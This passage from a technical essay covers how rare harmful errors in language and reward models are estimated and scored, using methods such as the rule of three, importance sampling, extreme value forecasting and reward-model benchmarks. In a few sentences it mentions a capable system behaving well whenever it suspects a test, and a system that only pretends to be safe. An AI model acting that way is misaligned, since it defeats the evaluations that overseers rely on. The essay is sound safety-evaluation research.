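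A better defence may be to optimise approval among the annotators who rate an answer lowest. Suppose 95 of 100 annotators approve an answer that recommends a fatal drug combination, and the other five, who are pharmacists, reject it. Average approval is 95%, but approval among the lowest-rating 5% of annotators is zero, so risk-averse training would penalise the answer heavily. It would do the same if the five were careless annotators rejecting a good answer, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell the two cases apart.

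## How can errors too rare to appear in the data be found and measured?

Weights, harm limits and tail-risk objectives work only on errors that appear in the data. If one comparison in a million involves a fatal drug interaction, a dataset of 25,000 random pairs has a 97.5% chance of containing none. Reweighting can't help in that case, because a weight only multiplies the loss on examples in the dataset.

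### The rule of three

Testing runs into the same difficulty. Suppose a policy fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that n trials produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

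p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure exclude rates above about 1 in 1,000, and excluding rates above one in a million takes about three million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 4.7 million trials in total to exclude rates above one in a million.

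Some of the earlier examples required an error rate that low. Three million trials are few compared with the samples needed, according to learning theory, to train a model to that rate, because testing one fixed model is easier than picking the best of many. But someone has to judge all three million outputs, which would take about 25 years of full-time work at a minute each.

The trials must also resemble real use, and the judge must recognise every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Three million outputs from 300 prompts also don't count as three million independent trials, because a failure that depends on the prompt has only 300 chances to appear.

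A test that finds no failures doesn't set a lower bound on the failure rate. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when the true rate is far below 1/n, a test of n samples will nearly always find no failures, whether that rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

### Collecting informative cases

A developer who can recognise critical prompts can oversample them and then correct for the oversampling when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is critical. A random test set of 10,000 comparisons contains about ten critical ones, and even if the reward model ranks all ten correctly, its error rate on critical comparisons could be as high as 26%. If the developer instead collects 5,000 critical and 5,000 routine comparisons, and the model makes no errors on the critical ones, that upper bound falls to 0.06%.

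The correction restores the original proportions:

overall error rate = 0.001 × (critical error rate) + 0.999 × (routine error rate).

If the model misranks 5 of the critical comparisons and 50 of the routine ones, the raw error rate is 0.55%, but the rate corrected for oversampling is 1.0%. Oversampling makes the estimate for routine comparisons less precise, raising its standard error by about 41%. In training, it has the same effect on the average loss as giving each critical pair 999 times its normal weight, but it also supplies new examples. It doesn't help with dangers that the developer has classified as routine.

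Developers can also choose which comparisons to send to judges. A common rule is to pick those where the model's uncertainty, measured by entropy, is highest. Suppose a model assigns 50% probability to a user wanting a comma, and an error there has a loss of 1. It assigns 99% probability to one of two doses being the one the user needs, and an error there has a loss of 10,000. The entropy is 0.69 nats for the comma and 0.06 for the dose, so the rule selects the comma comparison.

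Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, proposed choosing questions by how much could go wrong. Their robots plan paths for a user who cares about several features, such as speed or distance from other cars, with unknown weights. If the robot follows path P and the user's true weights are w, its regret is

(cost of P under w) / (cost of the best path under w).

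For any two candidate sets of weights, the method adds the regret of acting on each when the other is true, then multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both. It shows the user the two paths whose weights give the largest product. In the invented example, with costs in place of ratios, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 for the comma and 0.01 × 0.99 × 20,000 = 198 for the dose.

Wilde and colleagues compared their regret-based rule with an entropy-based one in simulated driving, using ten questions per run and 200 runs. In a version with four features, the two rules did about equally well, although the entropy rule estimated the weights more accurately. In a version with more features, the entropy rule still had a median excess cost of about 5% after ten questions, while the regret rule's excess cost was close to zero in three quarters of runs after eight questions.

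The regret rule's questions were also easier. In the simple version, simulated users answered 94% of them correctly, compared with 84% for the entropy rule. But these users erred mostly when two paths were nearly equally good, so the simulation made high-stakes questions easy. Human judges may disagree most when the stakes are highest, as the psychiatrists did.

This approach also depends on the model giving some probability to the dangerous possibility. If the model gives no probability to two drugs being dangerous together, the estimated regret is zero and the method never requests a comparison about them. The chosen comparisons are also unrepresentative, so the error rate on them is a poor estimate of the error rate in use. To estimate that rate, a developer needs either a separate random sample or known selection probabilities to correct for how the comparisons were chosen.

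### Adversarial search

Adversarial training depends on adversarial search, or red-teaming, in which people or other models look for inputs that make the policy do harm. Finding one such input proves that the failure is possible, though a million random trials might not reveal it.

Finding a failure with an optimiser doesn't show how likely the failure is. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that an optimiser can find failures too rare to matter in practice. The high-scoring token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found is an example.

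An unsuccessful search is just as hard to interpret. The optimiser may have got stuck or searched the wrong kind of input, and Wu and Hilton cite evidence that defences trained against one search method transfer poorly to others. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) adds that attackers may search harder than the developer did, and that a capable system might behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

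The same essay suggests treating the red team as a random process that generates inputs. The probability that this process produces a failure is well defined even if it hasn't produced one yet, and some methods can estimate it with far fewer trials than the rule of three requires.

### Importance sampling

The best-established way is importance sampling, which extends oversampling with correction to individual outputs. Instead of sampling from the real distribution p, one samples from another distribution q in which failures are common, and estimates the failure rate by

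(1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × (1 if xᵢ is a failure, 0 otherwise).

Weighting each sample from q by the ratio p/q removes the bias. Suppose an output is harmful with probability 1 in 10,000 under p and one half under q, and that q raises the probability of every harmful output by the same factor. Each harmful sample then has a weight of 0.0002. With 500 samples, the estimate has a standard error of about 4.5% of the true value. Sampling directly from p would require five million outputs for the same precision.

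In practice the saving is smaller, because no available q raises the probability of all harmful outputs equally. If q almost never produces some type of harm, the estimate will usually omit it. The formula is still correct on average only because such an output very occasionally appears with an enormous weight.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole answers from language models. To show why it is needed, they first gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the training, and had another model judge the answers. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

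| Model | One answer, most likely token at each step | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, not the share of answers that were harmful. The other 26% of requests drew none, but by the rule of three, each could still draw a harmful answer up to three times in 10,000.

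False alarms could inflate these figures. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. With that error rate, though, Olmo-3-7B could hardly have scored as low as 17.9%. If the false-alarm rate is similar for all five models, false alarms explain at most about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points.

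For importance sampling, Angell and colleagues drew answers from modified versions of the models that gave harmful answers more often. They then weighted those answers to estimate how often the original models would give harmful ones. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 direct samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

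The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, because 10,000 direct samples are too few to check a probability of one in a million. Even at 1 in 1,000, the direct estimate is based on about ten harmful answers and has a 95% interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. (The paper misprints the upper limit as 0.018%.) The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can use it only on open models or with the developer's help.

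Even a precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to a whole class of requests, because small changes of wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in eight million in the original wording and 28% in the worst rephrasing. If users were equally likely to use each of the 26 wordings, the average probability would be at least 1.1%, over 80,000 times the estimate for the original.

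### Estimating without a failing input

Importance sampling still has to find some failures to estimate how likely they are. The Alignment Research Center argues that this method won't be enough for the rarest catastrophes, and that we could instead estimate their probability from the network's structure.

Its example is a catastrophe that requires 20 internal features of a network to be active at once. If each is independently active on 1% of inputs, the probability is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. No practical sample is large enough to estimate that probability directly, but a few thousand inputs are enough to estimate how often each feature is active.

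The estimate assumes that the features are independent. If a single cause activates all 20, the true probability is 1%, and the estimate is too low by 38 orders of magnitude. The essay gives a related example in which a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input in one layer, computes it again in the next, and checks whether the two results agree. They always agree, but an estimator that models one layer at a time and doesn't detect that both layers do the same calculation treats the results as separate coin flips and puts the probability of agreement at 50%.

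Accurate estimates for arbitrary networks are probably out of reach, because the general problem is at least NP-hard. The Alignment Research Center hopes to solve a less demanding problem: detecting when a system would sometimes cause a catastrophe deliberately. A system that only pretends to be safe would occasionally misjudge whether it was being tested, so its probability of catastrophe, though tiny, should be far higher than that of a system that could only cause one by accident. This approach requires a detector with some chance of recognising the catastrophe, and nobody yet knows how to build one reliably. The Center also reports that its methods had not outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

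Wu and Hilton's paper reports experiments of this kind. They define low probability estimation as finding

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from a known distribution D,

where M is the model and C is a yes-or-no test of its output. In their experiments, the event was that a small language model would predict one particular token next. The models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, such as random English words. The researchers ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had a budget of 65,536 runs, too few for direct sampling to see most of these tokens even once.

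Two of the methods used importance sampling. One treated each input position separately and raised the probability of tokens that, on average, pushed the model towards the target. The other changed an input one token at a time in a guided random walk, which can find tokens that work only in combination.

The other two methods extrapolated from ordinary inputs. The more successful one, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each of the network's final internal states into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, enough to contain one-in-a-billion events.

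Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat a simple normal approximation. The separate-position method did better on smaller models and the random walk did better on larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD for two reasons. First, some failures are practically impossible to find even though their probability is easy to estimate. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can construct an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate because the outputs behave like random numbers. Second, training a model to reduce an estimate that doesn't rely on failing inputs might remove dangers that no search would find, whereas training it to reduce an importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training.

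A newer method does much better than direct sampling, though only in a simplified setting. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method calculates how each layer changes the mean and covariance of the inputs, along with higher-order statistics that describe departures from a normal distribution, without running any inputs through the network.

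In one test, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 direct samples, and its relative error was below 30% for events with a probability of around two in a million. That many direct samples would almost never include such an event. The method outperformed direct sampling and three other baselines down to probabilities nearly 100 times smaller.

The method doesn't account for how training changes a network's weights. This may be why it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training when Wu and colleagues used it to train a small network to imitate another. Extending the method to trained networks is an open problem, and so is handling inputs whose distribution nobody can write down, such as users' questions.

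### Forecasting from small tests

Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures by extrapolating from the worst cases in a small test. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be small but nonzero, so queries that have never produced a bad answer are still informative.

The forecast uses extreme value theory, which describes how the largest of many random values grows with their number. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

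ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that for the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. If Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then

ln(1/n) = a · Q(n) + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln p for the worst query by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1%. The factor is then two thirds, which gives the following forecasts.

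| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% |

The main experiments used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size and forecast size, 72% were that close. Only 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

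Some of the forecasts were far off. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of the same forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest were off by at least 3.5 orders on average. A developer who relied on a single forecast could therefore be badly misled.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single run of the model, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. Its predictions of whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct in 75% of cases. Importance sampling could reduce the computation such measurements need. Angell and colleagues used their own estimates of risk on 30% of their 7,725 rephrased requests to accurately predict the worst risk among the rest. However, the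 split was random, so the two groups probably contained different wordings of the same requests.

The total risk can be high even when no single query is likely to elicit a harmful answer. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

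Extrapolation works only if the failures in deployment lie further along the same tail. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries came from the same distribution, and they forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. If a model misbehaves only when a certain phrase appears, and that phrase occurs once in a million queries, the ten riskiest queries in a test of 1,000 probably show no sign of the misbehavior.

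### Scoring an estimate of a rare probability

Comparing estimators requires a loss that measures how wrong an estimate of a small probability is. Squared error is unsuitable for this. If a failure has a probability of one in ten million and the estimate is zero, the squared error is only 10⁻¹⁴, even though an estimate of zero means the failure cannot happen.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of losses called the shifted-power Bregman loss. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, the loss is

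B(q | p) = ∫ (t − q) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p.

The factor (t + ε)^(−α) is largest near zero, so errors towards zero cost more. The exponent α controls how much more, and the small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is exactly zero. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula becomes

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1,

the Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used. For a tenfold underestimate, q/p is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70. For a tenfold overestimate, q/p is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40.

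Parulekar and Liu also multiply each loss by q^(α−2) so that the most common events don't dominate an average over many events. The loss then depends only on the ratio between estimate and truth, apart from a small effect of ε that the table leaves out.

| Error | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold underestimate | 2.96 | 6.70 |
| Tenfold overestimate | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| Hundredfold underestimate | 16.2 | 94.4 |
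| Hundredfold overestimate | 16.2 | 3.6 |

At α = 1.5, errors in both directions are penalized equally. At α = 3, a tenfold underestimate is penalized 100 times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest values from 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk, where false alarms are tolerable.

One might expect such a lopsided loss to reward exaggeration, but it doesn't. The slope of B with respect to the estimate is

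(p − q) × (p + ε)^(−α).

If the estimator is unsure of q, the expected slope of the loss is (p − E[q]) × (p + ε)^(−α). The second factor is always positive, so it affects how steeply the loss rises but not where the minimum lies. The best report is therefore p = E[q], the estimator's average for q, for any α and ε. If the true probability is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 100 million, the best report is about one in two million. With squared error on a logarithmic scale, the best report would be one in ten million.

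Parulekar and Liu state that the extra weight q^(α−2) creates no incentive to misreport, which is true if the estimator knows q. But for the uncertain estimator in the example, the best report at α = 1.5 falls to one in ten million, because the rarer possibility gets ten times the weight. At α = 2 the weight is always 1, so the problem disappears.

The choice of α can change which estimator performs best. Parulekar and Liu used Wu and Hilton's benchmark to test splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of steps, each fairly likely given the one before, and multiplies the steps' probabilities. If 40% of simulated cases pass each step, an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 steps. The simulation changes the network's internal states directly instead of searching for real inputs. The table compares the average losses of splitting and QLD.

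| Model | Splitting, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 2 | QLD, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
| 2 layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

QLD tends to overestimate. Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but it takes 300 to 400 times as long and its estimates are more scattered. Its worst underestimates incur very large losses at α = 2. Under that loss, scatter alone is a reason to raise the estimates. If the logarithms of an estimator's errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the average true probability is about 14 times the estimate. Such an estimator would score best if its results were multiplied by about 14.

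Both methods had far lower average losses than the two importance sampling methods, reversing Wu and Hilton's ranking. Part of the reason is that Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in the published QLD code. They also scored the raw estimates, whereas Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which removed zeros. The importance sampling methods often returned zero because they found no input that produced the target token.

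The penalty for an estimate of zero depends heavily on ε. At α = 2 and the ε used in these tests, an estimate of zero incurs a loss of about 3,000 if the true probability is one in a billion and about 300,000 if it is one in ten million. The loss is therefore no longer independent of how rare the event is when an estimator returns zero. QLD had the lowest loss at α = 2 for every ε at or above the value used, but the size of its lead over importance sampling depends on ε.

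The "true" probabilities are uncertain too. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times even in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the events with the fewest occurrences, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5.

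## How should a reward model be scored when mistakes differ in consequence?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. A useful score would predict how good a policy trained on that reward model will be, and would fall further for dangerous mistakes than for trivial ones. Current benchmark scores predict policy quality in some settings, but they aren't designed to penalize dangerous mistakes more heavily.

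### What benchmark scores predict

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. Most prompts come with one correct answer and three wrong ones. A reward model passes one of these prompts if it scores the correct answer highest, so random guessing would pass about 25% of them.

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model should prefer |
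|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | An answer that stays on topic |
| Factuality | 475 | An answer without factual errors |
| Safety | 450 | An answer that declines a harmful request |
| Math | 183 | A correct solution |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | An answer that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow |

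The benchmark's final score is the plain average of its six domain scores, so the weight of a mistake depends on how many prompts its domain contains. A mistake on one of the 160 instruction prompts, such as preferring a response that uses a forbidden letter, lowers the score 2.8 times as much as a mistake on one of the 450 safety prompts, such as preferring a response that helps with a crime.

The overall ranking can hide large differences in safety. In the published results, the reward model in second place misjudged 8.7% of the safety prompts, while the one in 15th place misjudged 3.1%. However, a reward model that always preferred refusals would apparently get a perfect safety score, because each safety prompt comes with one answer that declines and three that comply.

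The benchmark predicts the results of best-of-n sampling well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks, and the correlation between benchmark score and average result was 0.87. The sets included mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but none measured harm.

Benchmark scores predicted policy quality much less well for training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy gradient method. Among 17 reward models, the weakest on the benchmark also gave weak policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave policies of about the same quality. Some top scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. The paper's advice is to train one's own base model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model.

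Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared accuracy with regret. They trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped, then let each one in turn play the part of the true reward for the other nine. Regret here is the share of the possible improvement that a policy misses because it trained on the wrong reward:

regret = 1 − (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)),

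where J is the average true reward, π₀ the policy before training, π the policy trained on the flawed scores, and π* a policy trained in the same way on the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the fraction in this formula was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Even so, reward models with nearly the same accuracy led to quite different regret.

Which test pairs were most informative depended on how hard the policy would be optimised. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted regret best on pairs whose better answer was of middling quality, but for PPO, which optimises harder, it predicted regret best on pairs whose better answer ranked near the top.

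### Why equally accurate reward models teach differently

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between scores, but policy gradient training depends on it. Suppose a policy produces a safe recipe and a poisonous one equally often, and the reward model scores the safe one higher by 0.01. The ranking is correct, but the policy initially shifts toward the safe recipe only a hundredth as fast as it would with a gap of 1.

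Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem about reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own outputs. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The variance can be arbitrarily small even when a reward model ranks every pair correctly, so training with such a model can be arbitrarily slow. Training can also be fast with a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if it scores one good output well above the rest.

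To test this, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from other sources. They made a sixth by squeezing the simulated true reward's scores together without changing their order. The table shows three of the six, with all scores on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other outputs |
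|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on other outputs only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect ranker raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's outputs and −0.51 for accuracy on other outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlations are largely due to the deliberate inclusion of the squeezed model, and the sample was only six reward models. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because under a flawed reward model the true reward levels off sooner and may fall.

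The distances between reward scores don't matter in best-of-n sampling, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This may be partly why benchmark scores predict best-of-n results better than they predict training results. Reward variance doesn't measure the consequences of mistakes. A reward model can have high variance just because it gives very different scores to responses that differ only in their commas.

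### Pessimistic scores

A reward model's score in its weakest area may predict the resulting policy's performance better than its average score does. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to train nine copies of a Llama model by direct preference optimisation. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between anonymous answers, then cast 12,190 votes on these policies and a few untrained ones.

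The researchers measured each reward model on six categories of prompts, such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts. When they summarised the six results by a low quantile instead of the average, the correlation with the votes rose for nearly every metric, reaching 0.80 for accuracy. They attribute this to a policy's ability to exploit any area in which its reward model is weak.

With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about 0.29 to 0.96, so the advantage of pessimistic scores is promising but needs to be replicated. The study also measured outcomes by popularity with voters, and the researchers had removed unsafe prompts from the training conversations. The weakest topic category may be unrelated to the most dangerous one.

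In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) cites the result as a reason to design leaderboards for finding shortcomings. He also objects that reward-model benchmarks overlook calibration, which is needed to set any refusal threshold based on the consequences of mistakes.

### Harm-aware ranking accuracy

Shang and colleagues adjust ranking accuracy to forgive errors that, by their theory of benign errors, shouldn't slow training down. Let r⁺ be the score of the preferred output, r⁻ the highest score among the rejected outputs, and V̄ the average score of the policy's own outputs for the same prompt. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts a prompt as correct if r⁻ < r⁺. Harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct if

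r⁻ < max(r⁺, V̄).

Suppose the reward model gives the policy's outputs an average score of 0.2. If it scores the preferred output −0.1 and the rejected one 0.1, the order is wrong, but both scores are below average, so training will tend to make both outputs rarer. The metric does not count this error. If the scores are instead 0.3 and 0.5, training will tend to favour the worse output, so the metric counts the error. A second version of the metric also weights each example by how likely the policy is to produce the outputs in it.

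"Harm" here still means harm to the progress of training, not to people. Among the errors that count, ranking a poisonous recipe first is therefore penalized as heavily as ranking an answer with a misplaced comma first. The probability weights would make this problem worse for rare dangers, because they reduce the influence of outputs that the policy seldom produces.

To test the metric, the researchers trained four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with each of 13 reward models. They used another reward model as a proxy for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better than ordinary accuracy with the gain in true reward. Choosing the reward model by harm-aware accuracy instead of ordinary accuracy also usually gave a gain closer to that of the best of the 13. Weighting by probability did not consistently help.

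The correlations nevertheless stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.55 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. Wen and colleagues found much higher correlations, probably because their reward models differed mainly in how many labels were wrong. Publicly available reward models differ in many other ways, including their base models, training data and spread of scores. Shang and colleagues conclude that robust evaluation may require more than adjustments to ranking accuracy.

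### Accuracy weighted by cost

The simplest score that reflects consequences is cost-weighted accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly when each pair is weighted by the harm from misranking it. Model A scores 99.5% and Model B scores 81.7%, so the safer model ranks first.

These weights make the score noisy, because the 10,000 comparisons carry only about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. One more critical mistake would lower either model's score by 9 percentage points. Model A's lead comes from two critical comparisons that it ranked correctly and Model B did not. If the two models were equally reliable on critical comparisons, two such disagreements would both favour the same model half the time. The test is therefore weak evidence that Model A is safer.

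The remedy is to oversample critical comparisons and then correct for it. Suppose a reward model misranks 1% of critical comparisons and 5% of routine ones, and that one comparison in 1,000 is critical in actual use. Its expected harm per comparison is then

0.001 × 10,000 × 1% + 0.999 × 1 × 5% = 0.15.

The table shows how precisely a test of 10,000 comparisons can estimate this figure after the correction.

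| Critical comparisons | Routine comparisons | Standard error of the estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,990 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.03 |
| 8,200 | 1,800 | 0.01 |

With ten critical comparisons, the standard error is twice the quantity being estimated. The split in the last row is close to the best possible, but few developers could collect 8,200 different critical comparisons with reliable labels. Even 1,000 would cut the standard error to a tenth of what it is with ten.

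### Regret and severity levels

Pairwise metrics count every pair of answers, although a user sees only the answer the reward model ranks highest. A metric can instead measure regret, which is the value of the best answer minus the value of the one ranked highest. If a prompt has three good answers worth 1, 0.9 and 0.8 and a poisonous one worth −10,000, ranking the 0.9 answer highest gives a regret of 0.1, while ranking the poisonous one highest gives a regret of 10,001.

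| Order according to the reward model | Pairs in the right order | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.9, 1, poison | 3 of 6 | 0.2 |
| Poison, 1, 0.9, 0.8 | 3 of 6 | 10,001 |
| 1, poison, 0.9, 0.8 | 4 of 6 | 0 |

The first two reward models have the same ranking accuracy, but only the second selects the poisonous answer. The third model's regret is zero as long as the best answer is available. If the policy had produced only two of the four answers, chosen at random, the third model would have selected the poisonous one a third of the time, for an average regret of over 3,300. Testers should therefore average regret over many samples of answers and over several sample sizes.

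Frick and colleagues include a score of this kind, but it counts all errors equally. For every sample size from 1 to 32, it measures how often the reward model picks a wrong answer when a correct one was available. Plain accuracy predicted the votes better, though they suggest that best-of-n measures may be more useful for training methods with a higher risk of over-optimisation. The score would account for consequences if it measured how much harm the chosen answer would do, instead of whether the answer is wrong.

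Regret and cost-weighted accuracy both require a numerical estimate of how severe each harm is, and these estimates can be wrong by large factors. Developers can avoid committing to one set of estimates by publishing the error rate at each level of severity. The table gives these rates for Models A and B, with 95% upper bounds in brackets.

| Severity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine (9,990 comparisons) | 5.0% (5.4%) | 1.0% (1.2%) |
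| Critical (10 comparisons) | 0% (26%) | 20% (51%) |

Readers can now choose their own weights for each kind of mistake. Model A made 402 more routine mistakes and two fewer critical ones, so it did less harm on this test if a critical mistake is more than 201 times as bad as a routine one. Readers can also see from the upper bounds how little evidence the test provides about critical comparisons, which a single weighted score would hide.

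A benchmark that needs one headline number could use accuracy at the most severe level, much like the pessimistic scores. Using the lowest accuracy across levels is less sound, because the lowest of several noisy results tends to be too low. If a reward model's true accuracy is 90% on each of six levels with 100 comparisons each, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 86% on average. The level with the lowest accuracy may also be one where mistakes are harmless.

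### The forecaster's dilemma

If a harm model is tested only on past disasters, a model that always predicts disaster will score well. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this problem applies to forecasts in general. It introduces the problem with the trial of six scientists and an official over their failure to warn the public before a 2009 earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. A court convicted all seven of manslaughter, but Italy's supreme court later acquitted the scientists.

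In their simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. One forecaster reports the predictable part, a second always reports the long-run average, and an "extremist" reports the predictable part plus 2.5. The table gives each forecaster's mean squared error.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.67 | 2.12 |
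| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. When the predictable part of the outcome dominates, the well-informed forecaster is also the best on the extreme cases.

Giving bad outcomes a larger weight causes the same problem as discarding the others. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Lerch and colleagues cite a proof that multiplying a proper score by a weight w(y) that varies with the outcome y makes it improper. If the true distribution is g(y), the best report becomes proportional to w(y) × g(y), which exaggerates the probability of outcomes with larger weights.

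In the earlier example of weighted training, a weight of 9,999 on harmful cases raised the best output for a risk of 1 in 10,000 to 50%. Testers who use the same weight would prefer a harm model that outputs 50%, with an expected logarithmic loss of 1.4, to one that outputs the true risk, with an expected loss of 9.2.

Testers can safely weight a preference pair if they set the weight before they know the label and apply it equally to both ways of misranking the pair. The weight then reflects the stakes of the comparison without favouring either answer. When testers score decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, they can also penalise a miss by 9,999 points and a false alarm by 1. This score rewards the decisions with the lowest expected penalty, provided that the test keeps all the harmless cases and penalises false alarms on them. A model that refused everything would get full marks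 on a test made up only of requests that deserve a refusal.

Lerch and colleagues describe proper scores that still emphasise extremes. One of them, the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, is

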